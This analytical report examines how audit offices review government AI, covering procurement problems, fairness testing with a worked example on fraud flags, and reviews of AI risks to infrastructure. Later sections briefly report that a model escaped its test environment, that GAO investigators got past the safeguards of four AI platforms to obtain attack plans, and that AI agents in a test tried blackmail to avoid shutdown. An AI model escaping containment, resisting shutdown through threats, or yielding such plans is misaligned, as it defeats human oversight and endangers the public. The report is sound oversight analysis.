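Most agencies buy their AI from companies, so the contract often determines what they can test, see and share. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases by the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole government. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and other agreements and interviewed staff who worked on the purchases. They chose the 13 for variety, so the results do not show how common each problem is.

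The main finding was that none of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to record what they learned from buying AI, although OMB wanted agencies to share such knowledge through a central website.

FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used a model to assess building damage from aerial images. Its officials found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problem. FEMA later kept the supplier for another 12 months, so staff elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing its weaknesses. FEMA also could not share the model's results with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the necessary data rights in the contract. The agency had retired the system by February 2026.

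Veterans Affairs retired a system that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts after officials decided it was not enough of an improvement to justify the cost. They kept no record of the lessons, which managers of the department's several other AI purchases for suicide prevention could have used.

In other cases the contract caused the trouble. Maven is a military system that looks for possible targets in images. The department first funded it without well-defined requirements to move fast, and officials then found they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries. To meet a deadline, FEMA used an existing contract to buy the system for a second project, which used generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. As a result, FEMA could not require the supplier to test the system after the purchase. GSA acquired a chatbot it had never asked for because the supplier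 of its building maintenance software added one.

Costs were hard to predict as well. One supplier asked the Army for licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software, or more than $500 million a year in total, and the Army refused.

Officials at all four agencies and the Commerce Department also described six common difficulties: a lack of technical experts, slow procedures, vague requirements, and trouble with data rights, testing and prices. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that a standard contract could take two years to award. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, said that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

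The 44 contracts dated from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued its current instructions on buying AI that April. The auditors could fairly use those instructions to judge whether agencies were ready to share lessons, but not to judge the earlier contracts. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require staff to record lessons, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

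### When the guidance is the subject

An agency can follow its instructions fully and still be at risk if the instructions are poor. GAO therefore examined OMB's guidance on AI and privacy in a March 2026 audit. No law listed what such guidance should contain, so the auditors had to develop their own criteria.

The auditors brought together 12 experts for a three-day online discussion in January 2025. The experts identified ten privacy risks, such as AI revealing people's identities by combining anonymous datasets, and 13 challenges in dealing with such risks. The auditors dropped three challenges that OMB could not reasonably be expected to address and compared its guidance, as it stood in January 2026, with the other ten. The guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed eight.

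A score of "partly" applies to any guidance that addresses some but not all aspects of a challenge, so it could mean the guidance is nearly complete or barely started. For example, OMB's guidance covers testing AI models but does not explain how to avoid exposing sensitive data during a test.

A challenge could be rated "fully" even if the guidance only encouraged agencies to act on it. One of the two challenges with that rating was the lack of federal staff who can use AI while protecting privacy, and the guidance encourages agencies to recruit technical talent and train their staff. GAO said these efforts should help if agencies carry them out effectively. But the procurement audit, published less than three weeks later, found that officials at all five agencies it covered had trouble getting access to experts.

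GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps, either by updating the guidance or by helping agencies share information about privacy risks. OMB did not comment on the draft.

### Inspectors general and an Australian example

An inspector general oversees one department and can follow its AI more closely than GAO can. In January 2025 the inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security reported that the department had issued AI guidance, appointed a chief AI officer and set up working groups. The inspector general also found that the department still needed to do more to carry out its AI strategy and ensure that its AI complied with privacy and civil rights requirements.

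In January 2026 the inspector general for Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, although its clinicians could use chat tools in patient care. A doctor who notices a chatbot inventing a drug dose, for example, needs somewhere to report it. The office published the warning before it had finished its review because a patient could come to harm in the meantime. GAO has described the same department's difficulties in more general terms that help a budget committee, including trouble following federal AI policy, hiring AI staff and securing sensitive data.

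Australia's national audit office reported in February 2025 that the country's tax office had only partly effective arrangements for AI. The tax office had a process for assessing whether its use of data was ethical, but the auditors found that it had not completed these assessments for nearly three-quarters of the AI models it was using. In the terms of GAO's Yellow Book, the tax office had a control but had largely failed to implement it.

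### Findings that keep coming back

Almost all of these audits found a shortage of skilled people, as did the European project. Agencies need these experts to use AI, and would also need them to work out why a system had started behaving strangely and whether it was safe to turn back on. An agency that already has vacancies is unlikely to fill them during an emergency.

Agencies also know too little about the AI they have bought. The Air Force could not inspect its suppliers' models, and one of FEMA's projects had no contractual right to have its system tested. If such a system failed badly, investigators would depend on the company that built it to explain why. Agencies can partly address this by asking for test results and data rights before they sign a contract, because these are much harder to get afterwards.

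Agencies tend to watch a system less closely once it is running. Three of the Pentagon's ten respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor the outputs, and FEMA's officials noticed errors but did not document them. One exception is GSA, which runs a series of tests on the leading models in its government-wide chatbot service and compares the results over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. Repeating the tests could also reveal that an update had made a model less reliable.

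These findings are mainly about agencies' readiness to use AI. The procurement audit also touches on preparedness, because a damage assessment that FEMA cannot share with a state government is of limited use after any disaster, but the auditors found this problem while studying contracts. None of these audits was designed to assess whether a department could cope with an attack by someone else's AI, and GAO's framework would not have led auditors to do so.

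### Do audits reward paperwork?

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made the best-known case against this style of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Power argued that auditors often cannot judge the quality of complex work directly, so they check the organisation's own system of control instead, looking for policies, records and named people in charge. Organisations learn what auditors want and produce more of it. In some organisations this paperwork has little effect on the real work, while in others staff reshape the work to suit the audit. Either way, the public can take comfort from a good report without learning much about performance.

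Audits of AI seem likely to focus on whether an agency has documents such as an AI strategy, because anyone can check that. Few auditors can judge a model's behaviour, and a supplier may not let them try.

One GAO recommendation fits Power's description. GAO had asked the Defense Department to make its future AI strategies more comprehensive and to consider the practices in the accountability framework. In November 2023 the department issued a strategy that included the framework's four principles. GAO correctly closed the recommendation as implemented, since it had asked for a better strategy and the department had written one. But the Responsible AI council stopped meeting about a year later, so the number of closed recommendations would have been a misleading measure of progress.

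A defender of audits can answer that documents are useful. Staff cannot rehearse an unwritten plan, and a manager can escape blame for a task that no document assigns. FEMA's experience supports this, since a one-page note on the damage model's errors might have helped staff across the country. Auditing standards also call for checking whether a control works, not only whether it exists. On this view, Power's criticism applies to auditors who stop too early, and the remedy is to examine more of what happened.

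The strength of that reply depends on the quality of the audits, and the three large GAO audits of 2026 differ considerably in how far they went beyond written policy.

| Audit | Evidence beyond written policy | What GAO asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Posts filled, council meetings, unfinished tasks, answers about ten uses | A council charter and action on staffing |
| Procurement | 44 contracts and agreements, staff accounts of 13 purchases | Policies that make staff record lessons |
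| Privacy | Experts' views on risks and challenges | Fuller guidance or more sharing of information |

The procurement audit went furthest beyond documents. Its auditors traced particular purchases and found what had gone wrong, including errors that no policy document would have revealed. However, they learned about the errors from officials and did not run the models themselves. The Pentagon audit's evidence was mixed. Its auditors found an empty post, which is a fact about the department regardless of its strategy, but the answers about the ten uses came from the people responsible for them. The privacy audit relied almost entirely on documents. This was reasonable because its purpose was to assess guidance, but its scores do not show whether anyone's data is safer.

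The right-hand column supports Power more than the middle column does. Even where the auditors had looked at events, they mostly asked for another document. The exception is the recommendation on Pentagon staff, which the department can satisfy only by finding people or changing how it uses them.

If the council's charter requires monthly meetings, the next auditor will have a clear criterion and can check it quickly. But the council could meet every month without settling anything. To find out whether it resolves problems, GAO could ask the Air Force and the other components that went without help in 2025 whether they have since brought the council a problem, and what happened next.

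## Tests of individual AI systems

In the audits described so far, most of the evidence about how an AI system behaved came from the people who ran it. Auditors can also examine the system itself by reading its code and checking its data, or by giving it cases whose answers they already know and counting its mistakes.

Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, distinguishes technology audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process audits, which examine how an organisation manages quality. Audit offices usually combine the two, and what an audit can prove depends largely on the balance between them.

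### The five-country white paper

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint white paper on auditing machine learning on 24 November 2020, according to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). Machine learning software works out its own rules from examples, while older software follows rules a programmer wrote. The five offices drew on pilot audits, their experience with ordinary software projects and scientific research, according to the German audit office's summary, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. They added a catalogue of suggested checks and a spreadsheet that produces a questionnaire for each audit.

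The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* describes the main risks. Developers often focus on improving one numerical score and neglect fairness or the law. The officials who will use the model may never tell the developers what they need. Many public bodies also rely on outside suppliers and can end up with a model that none of their staff know how to maintain.

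The table sets out the main checks. The match between checks and skills is approximate.

| Check | What the auditor asks for | What the auditor does | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and management | Goals, contracts, named owners | Compares results with the stated goal | Ordinary performance auditing |
| Data quality | Data sources, and the data used to build and test the model | Looks for errors, gaps and groups with too few records | Statistics, data protection law |
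| Performance | Test results and separate test data | Recalculates error rates, compares the model with alternatives | Statistics, machine learning |
| Fairness | Results for each group of people | Compares errors between groups | Statistics, equality law |
| Security | Access lists, logs, backups, records of changes | Checks who can alter the model or its data | IT auditing |
| Reproducibility | Code, and records of the software and hardware used | Rebuilds the model and compares the results | Programming, machine learning |

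An auditor without specialist training can do the first check and parts of several others. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, the Norwegian audit office's chief data scientist, suggests asking whether the agency has a clear goal for the system and whether anyone can maintain the model once the consultants leave. But this works only if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model.

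Performance is harder to check. If developers test a model on the data they used to build it, the results will probably look too good, like those of a pupil who saw the exam questions beforehand. Auditors therefore have to check whether the developers kept the test data separate from the training data. They can also train other models on the same data for comparison. If a simple model does nearly as well as a complicated one that the agency can't explain, the agency needs a good reason for choosing the complicated one.

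An agency that cannot reproduce its model may not know exactly what it is running. The National Audit Office says that auditors who check reproducibility themselves need to read common programming languages and understand the basics of machine learning and cloud computing. Audit offices are short of people with these skills.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch supreme audit institution, was one of the first to use a method like this. The government had no list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the court consulted public bodies and wrote one. The court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced this framework and reported that the algorithms it covered were not black boxes to the auditors.

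The court then applied the framework to nine algorithms, each at a different organisation. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the auditors looked for algorithms in use that had a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. They also wanted a mix of simple and complex algorithms from different areas of government. Because the auditors looked for risky cases, the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for Dutch algorithms in general.

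Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The other six did not.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photos | The same, plus no way to verify the results and no assessment of data protection |
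| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Decides on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak general IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awards housing benefit | Weak general IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak general IT controls |

General IT controls are the ordinary safeguards on any computer system, such as rules on who may log in. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An IT auditor could find this fault without knowing anything about AI, because it can also occur in ordinary systems such as payroll.

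Even the court's findings about bias were mostly about missing checks. It found that nobody was checking whether the police forecasts were biased, but did not report that they were. The passport office could not independently verify that its algorithm judged photographs correctly, and the court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

The court recommended written agreements with suppliers, better IT controls and regular checks for bias during an algorithm's design and use. The minister responsible, the State Secretary for Digitisation, promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to report to parliament.

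The court also warned that withdrawing an algorithm can be risky. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left civil servants with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

In October 2024 the court published a much broader count of 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. The count does not show whether the six organisations fixed their faults, but it suggests that the lessons had not spread far.

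### Four Norwegian systems

The National Audit Office of Norway combined the white paper and the Dutch framework into one set of questions and applied them to four systems for its report *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). The systems belonged to the tax administration, the labour inspectorate, a public pension fund and a hospital. Each helped staff make decisions, on medical diagnoses at the hospital and on administrative cases elsewhere. The agencies had built three of the systems and bought the fourth.

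The auditors found that the agencies had done more work on security, robustness and privacy than on equal treatment and explaining results. The agencies had run few tests for bias, and none had analysed whether its system worked equally well for different groups of people. The project teams assumed that treatment was equal because the system made the same calculations for everyone and a human always took part in the decision. The auditors pointed out that a system can lead to discrimination even when it only advises.

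According to the National Audit Office of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, auditors rated each answer low, medium or high, counted these ratings as 0, 0.5 or 1, and averaged them under each principle. This method is easy to follow but can hide a serious fault. For example, one of the six questions on equal treatment is whether the data and model cause discrimination. A system rated low on that question and high on the other five would score 83% on equal treatment.

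The auditors did not separately assess whether developers had built in security from the start. They reasoned that the agencies' general security management already covered most of it, and that none of the four systems was exposed to AI-specific attacks, such as an outsider corrupting the training data. A failure of the three systems built in-house would also not have endangered anyone's life or health. Omitting the assessment was reasonable for these systems, but auditors could not omit it for AI that helps run a power grid.

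### Newer guides

The five offices have since worked with Brazil's auditors on a new catalogue and tool. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* covers data and model development, evaluation before launch, control of later changes and monitoring of systems in daily use.

The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide*, dated 20 May 2026, follows an imaginary recruitment system from planning to retirement. The agency in the example wants the system to sort at least 90% of applications correctly. The system reaches 85% in testing, and once it is in use, an alarm goes off if accuracy falls below 80%. An auditor should ask why the agency launched the system when it had missed the target, and why the alarm was set even lower than the test result.

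### Comparing errors between two groups

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for fraud investigation, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats younger and older claimants alike. The auditor takes a random sample of 1,000 claims from each age group. Investigators then examine all 2,000 without knowing which the model flagged. Assume they always judge correctly whether a claim is fraudulent.

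| | Aged 35 or over | Under 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 40 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Honest claims | 950 | 900 |
| Honest claims flagged | 95 (10%) | 180 (20%) |
| Share of flagged claims that were fraudulent | 40 of 135 (30%) | 80 of 260 (31%) |

An honest younger claimant is twice as likely as an honest older one to face an investigation. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 13 percentage points. With a tenth as many claims, the interval would run from about zero to 20 points, and the auditor could not be sure a gap existed.

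Overall accuracy would not have revealed any of this. The model is right about 1,695 of the 2,000 claims, or 85%. A useless model that never flagged anyone would be right about 1,850, or 92.5%, because most claims are honest. Auditors therefore need to look at the kinds of error as well as overall accuracy.

Random sampling also matters because most agencies investigate mainly the claims that their model flags, so their records contain little information about honest people whose claims it didn't flag. An auditor who used only those records would see the last row of the table, where the two groups look almost identical, and might conclude that the model was fair.

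The agency could use that last row in its defence, since a flag means nearly the same thing for a younger claimant as for an older one. Both sides have their figures right. The measures are linked by a formula, in which precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent:

false alarm rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × fraud rate ÷ (1 − fraud rate)

The detection rate is 80% in both groups and precision is almost the same, but the fraud rate is 5% among older claimants and 10% among younger ones. The false alarm rate therefore has to be higher among younger claimants. The agency could lower that rate by requiring a higher score before it flags younger people, but it would then miss more fraud in that group and treat older and younger people with the same score differently.

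In 2016 journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). The company behind the tool disputed the claim of bias. Academics later listed dozens of definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. Governments often prefer measures of how reliable the predictions are, while civil rights groups tend to look at who bears the burden of investigations. Parliament or the courts have to choose between these measures, and an auditor should state which one the audit used.

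The check in the example therefore proves only that this version of the model flagged honest younger people more often than honest older people, among the claimants the agency had at the time. It does not prove that the difference is unlawful or show how much harm it does, since a false alarm might mean only a letter or three months without money.

The check also does not explain the gap. To look for a cause, the auditor could change only the age on each claim and rerun the model. If the flags changed, age was affecting the result directly. If they didn't, age might still matter through something related to it, such as a short work history. The National Audit Office of Norway therefore does not accept that a system is fair just because developers removed protected characteristics from its data.

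Finding the cause of a system's errors usually takes much more access than measuring them. In December 2021 Rotterdam's own court of audit warned that the city's model for predicting welfare fraud might be using inputs such as gender and area of residence, according to the Dutch magazine Compact. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of a system like this, and obtained all three for Rotterdam's. They could then see every input and study the design choices and the effects on different groups. COMPAS's makers kept its formula secret, so outsiders could measure its errors but not find their cause.

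### Why frontier models are harder to test

A fraud model makes one type of prediction about one kind of case, and the agency can usually find out later whether the prediction was right. The most capable general-purpose models differ in several ways that make the method less effective.

When a private company owns an AI system, an auditor may have no legal right to inspect its code and training data. Verma and colleagues name the lack of training data and providers' limits on access as particular obstacles to auditing large language models, the technology behind most chatbots. These obstacles make the data quality and reproducibility checks almost impossible. Even with full access, few audit offices could afford to rebuild a model that was very expensive to train.

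The same generative AI model can be used for very different tasks, such as summarising letters and searching software for security flaws. An auditor cannot judge how well it does the second task from its error rate on the first. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) argues that generative AI needs its own audit guidelines.

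Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. If an auditor runs 1,000 random tests and sees no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a model that handles a million requests a day, that could mean up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. The real risk could be higher, because the calculation only holds if the tests resemble actual use, and attackers look for requests that cause failures.

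A test result applies only to the version tested. A supplier can update a model without the agency doing anything, and the agency can change the model's behaviour by giving it new instructions or documents. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as its training data goes out of date. An audit that takes a year may describe a model that the supplier has already withdrawn, so agencies also need repeated tests like GSA's.

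**Agents.** When a model acts as an agent, small error rates add up over many steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Some mistakes will be harmless and the agent may correct others, so the auditor has to know what the agent could access or do at the time, as well as how many mistakes it made. An agent that can only draft a payment is much safer than one that can send it, even if both run on the same model. Testing an agent in realistic conditions can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed when a model escaped from its test environment.

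Audit offices can still test models from outside, as GAO showed in 2026 with a covert test of publicly available AI platforms. Such tests need no code or training data, and one clear failure proves that the system can fail. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, for the reasons given above. An outside tester also sees the model together with any filters the company has added, and may not be able to tell which of them produced an answer.

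Auditors can also examine the parts of a system that the agency controls. If a benefits agency let an AI agent pay claims, auditors could check which accounts the agent could use, how much it could spend without approval and whether the logs recorded every payment. They could also ask the weekend duty officer to stop the agent during a supervised test, then see whether any payments still went out. These checks would not require the supplier's permission to look inside the model.

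## Reviews of AI threats to infrastructure and security

Audits that test only the government's own AI do not cover outsiders' use of AI, such as a criminal group using a model to attack a water company. GAO has published most of the audit work on such threats. The most detailed example is its December 2024 audit of how federal agencies had assessed the risks of AI to critical infrastructure.

### Seventeen risk assessments

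The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water, dams, health care and financial services, each with at least one lead federal agency. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required the lead agencies to assess the potential risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and every year after that. Nine agencies had to do this: the Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration and seven departments (Homeland Security, Defense, Energy, Transportation, Agriculture, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services). They sent Homeland Security 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for a subsector.

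The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, gave the agencies a template and a list of three kinds of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on, and failures caused by badly designed or badly run AI. Because the list included attacks that use AI, the exercise covered preparedness for AI harm as well as readiness to use AI.

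GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) reviewed all 17 risk assessments. No committee had asked for the audit, but the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can start such work without a request. The auditors judged the assessments against six activities they chose from federal guidance, and they checked that choice with experts, including some at Homeland Security.

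| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Link those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

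To get full marks for identifying risks, an agency had to describe the threats, the weaknesses those threats could exploit, the likelihood of harm and its impact. Most assessments covered all of these except likelihood, which only one included. The level of risk combines likelihood with the size of the harm, and no agency had measured both.

The assessments also linked risks to remedies poorly. In one, officials wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name any. In another, they listed measures against AI-run attacks without matching them to specific risks.

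GAO did not disclose which sectors had which weaknesses, because the assessments might contain sensitive information. A member of Congress who reads the report can't tell whether the energy assessment was one of the better ones.

The agencies probably had a common reason for leaving the same thing out of 16 of the 17 assessments. Most of them told GAO that they had followed guidance and a template from Homeland Security, which had not asked for the likelihood or level of risk, or for links between risks and remedies. They also complained about the 90-day deadline and the lack of data on how their sectors used AI. GAO therefore made a single recommendation, that Homeland Security quickly update its guidance and template to fill the gaps and share the updates with all the lead agencies.

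Even a perfect set of assessments would have shown only that officials had thought about the risks. One assessment listed backup systems and kill switches for use if attackers compromised an AI system. GAO gave credit for listing such measures, but its auditors did not examine whether any power station or hospital had a kill switch, or whether the staff on duty could use it.

### What became of the recommendation

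Homeland Security agreed with GAO and had already begun to improve the template. In an August 2024 version, the department told agencies to link remedies to specific uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings, but GAO found that this version still did not fully cover likelihood. The department promised the remaining guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due.

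President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, the month of that deadline, ending its requirement for yearly assessments. GAO does not mention in its entry on the recommendation whether any agency submitted a second assessment.

GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Homeland Security attributes the delay to a different policy change. Under a March 2025 order on state and local preparedness, the government paused a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while it reviewed its policies. The department did not expect final guidance from the review before June 2026 and said agencies would then need more time to plan. In February 2026 it estimated that it would carry out GAO's recommendation by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised.

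A 2021 law still requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors, so a future auditor would have some legal basis for asking about AI. But the duty is general, and an agency might argue that a paragraph on AI in its ordinary cyber risk assessment meets it.

The delay also means the only assessments GAO has publicly reviewed date from January 2024, more than two years before AISI first reported a model breaking into even a small, weakly defended test network.

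### Why the missing numbers matter

Suppose a lead agency has identified three threats to its sector. The figures are invented.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Casualties if it happens | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Attackers take over a chemical plant's controls | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| B. An AI fault shuts down hospital equipment | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| C. Attackers open several large dams at once | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1 |

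The last column multiplies the chance by the casualties. It gives the average number of casualties a year over a very large number of similar years.

If the agency knew both the likelihood of each threat and the casualties it would cause, it would rank the threats A, B, C. If it knew only the casualties, it would put the dams first and the hospitals last, and if it knew only the likelihoods, it would put the hospitals first. Most of the 17 assessments described impact but not likelihood. Ranking threats on that basis tends to put the worst imaginable disaster first, however unlikely it is.

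The agency also needs to know which remedy reduces which risk. Suppose $10 million of work at the chemical plant would halve the chance of threat A, preventing 50 expected casualties a year, and $2 million of backup equipment for the hospitals would eliminate threat B, preventing 25. The plant is the larger risk, but the hospital equipment would prevent 12.5 expected casualties per million dollars, while the work at the plant would prevent only five. If money is short, the hospitals should come first. Ten of the 17 assessments did not link risks to remedies, so nobody could have used them for this calculation.

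The 1% is the least reliable number in the example. Officials can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, but they have no records of AI-run attacks on chemical plants. CISA officials told GAO that historical data was limited and might remain so.

Waiting for more data would not help much. If the true chance of an attack is 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, compared with about 99% if the true chance is 0.1% a year. A decade without an attack is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure. Yet threat A has 100 expected casualties a year at 1% and only ten at 0.1%, which would rank it below the hospitals. The chance may also change from year to year, because attackers look for poorly defended targets and can switch to better AI models as soon as they become available.

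An average also does not show how severe a single event would be. A sector that has 100 casualties every year has the same expected casualties per year as one that has 10,000 once a century. A city's hospitals might cope with the first, but the second would probably overwhelm them, so an emergency planner needs to see the size of the worst case separately.

A reasonable argument against asking agencies for these numbers at all is that an official under pressure from an auditor may make up a figure, and readers will then treat the invented 1% as a measurement. This would be the kind of paperwork Michael Power criticised.

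But an agency that leaves out the probability still has to decide what to protect. In the example, threats A and B have equal expected casualties when the chance of A is 0.25%. Officials may not know whether the real figure is 1% or 3% but still have good reasons to think it is above 0.25%, which is enough to rank A first. For unprecedented events, a range with written reasons would be more useful than a single figure or no estimate. An auditor could check those reasons and ask whether officials had revised the range when AI models improved.

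### AI agents in cyberattacks

Two years later, GAO examined AI-run attacks again in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026). The report is a technology assessment, which explains a technology and sets out policy options. GAO staff reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts.

GAO found that AI lets attackers work faster, on a larger scale and more accurately. For example, it makes convincing fraudulent emails and fake recordings easier to produce. Attackers are also starting to use AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

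GAO gives two examples from 2026. In June, investigators reported on an attacker who had built a laboratory where AI agents tested malicious software against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tried them out and reported the results. In the other case, from February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

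Both examples come from industry reports, and security companies have a commercial interest in publicising attacks. The laboratory suggests that attackers are using agents to get past defences that work today, whereas ordinary precautions, which an agency could take without knowing anything about AI, might have stopped much of the February attack.

Defenders also use AI, for instance to scan network traffic and find software flaws. However, GAO reported that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so an auditor would have no agreed way to measure whether an agency's AI defences could keep up with AI attackers. AISI's tests provide some evidence on attack, but its hardest test network had no human defenders.

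GAO set out 16 policy options under four goals.

| Goal | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improve cybersecurity guidance and practice | 4 | Share information about threats more effectively |
| Fill gaps in research | 3 | Expand the environments available for testing AI |
| Govern AI security tools throughout their use | 7 | Keep a fallback for critical functions |
| Strengthen the workforce | 2 | Maintain staff skills in current practices |

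The fallback would be simple rule-based tools or manual procedures that staff could use if an AI tool failed or behaved unexpectedly. Like the coastguard's paper charts described earlier, it would work only if staff still knew how to do the job without AI. Other options are to require human approval before an AI tool takes consequential action, or to keep autonomous AI out of important functions until someone has certified it.

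### Why GAO gave options and no verdict

GAO does not say in this assessment whether CISA, the Pentagon or any other body is prepared for AI-run attacks. According to GAO (2025), its technology assessments set out the main issues for policymakers, while its audit reports evaluate federal programmes and recommend improvements.

GAO's cybersecurity options are ideas that policymakers might adopt, not audit criteria, so an agency without a fallback has not necessarily failed. The options are meant for legislatures, standards bodies and companies as well as federal agencies, and GAO has no authority over most of these.

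Some of the options involve choices that an auditor should not make. Requiring human approval could stop an AI tool from shutting down a hospital network by mistake, but it could also delay the response to an attack that spreads in seconds. Elected politicians, or the officials they put in charge, should decide how much delay to accept.

The disadvantage of policy options is that no one has to act on them, and if everyone ignores one, there is no public record of the delay or the reason for it. Agencies can also be slow to carry out recommendations. The infrastructure recommendation is still open after two years, but anyone can look up the delay and the department's explanation.

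GAO came closest to a verdict when it explained why it had done the study, writing that the government was "still not operating at a pace commensurate with evolving cybersecurity threats". This is a serious criticism, but it covers the whole government and cyber threats in general.

An option could still lead to a proper audit later. If Congress required fallbacks, auditors could ask each agency for its plan and watch staff work for a day with their AI tools switched off.

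### Biological and chemical weapons

No supreme audit institution appears to have published an audit of how well its government could prevent or respond to a biological or chemical attack planned with the help of AI. Some secret work may exist, but it cannot inform public debate.

In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security sent the White House a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. President Biden's order had asked for an assessment of whether people could use AI to develop biological weapons. According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), the report described both benefits and dangers for biosecurity. It was the department's own analysis, so no independent auditor had judged whether the department was ready.

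GAO has audited how the Department of Health and Human Services reviews research on dangerous pathogens. It found that the department generally assessed an experiment's risks and proposed safeguards, but did not always share key information about those reviews with the public. Such reviews can keep the government from funding a dangerous experiment, but they would not stop someone working in secret with advice from a chatbot.

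By the end of the Biden administration, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, who coordinated agencies and advised senior officials. The Washington Post (2026) reported in August that staff cuts early in President Trump's second term had depleted this expertise, and that the White House was working to strengthen its safeguards again. An auditor could find out how many biological security specialists the White House has now and who would coordinate the agencies during an outbreak.

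Audit criteria would be harder to find. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the United States has no overarching biosecurity law. One federal programme with legal penalties covers certain biological agents and toxins. Other oversight depends on a mix of laws, guidance and self-regulation that varies with the experiment. The White House issued a new policy on high-risk biological research in July 2026, and an auditor could at least check whether agencies follow it.

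For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO investigators got past the safeguards of the four most widely used AI platforms and obtained information that could help someone plan a bombing or an attack on the power grid.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the test only once on each platform and that GAO did not reveal which platform gave which answers. The results are therefore good evidence that all four platforms could fail in spring 2026, but they do not show how often the platforms failed or which was safest. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. GAO did not assess whether the police would have noticed the preparations or how quickly engineers could have restored power, and it made no recommendations to any agency.

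### Loss of control

There also appears to be no published audit of whether a government could cope with AI systems acting beyond human control. An auditor might ask which official would first learn that a company's model had escaped from its test environment, or who could order the company to shut it down.

GAO's *AI Agents* (2025) comes fairly close to the subject. It is one of a series of two-page explainers that each take GAO about three months to produce. GAO warned that an agent could misunderstand its user's goal or act unethically to achieve it, and cited a test in which AI agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. It also warned that such behaviour could go unnoticed without enough oversight, and that many existing ways of testing AI are unsuitable for agents because they don't account for how agents interact with other systems.

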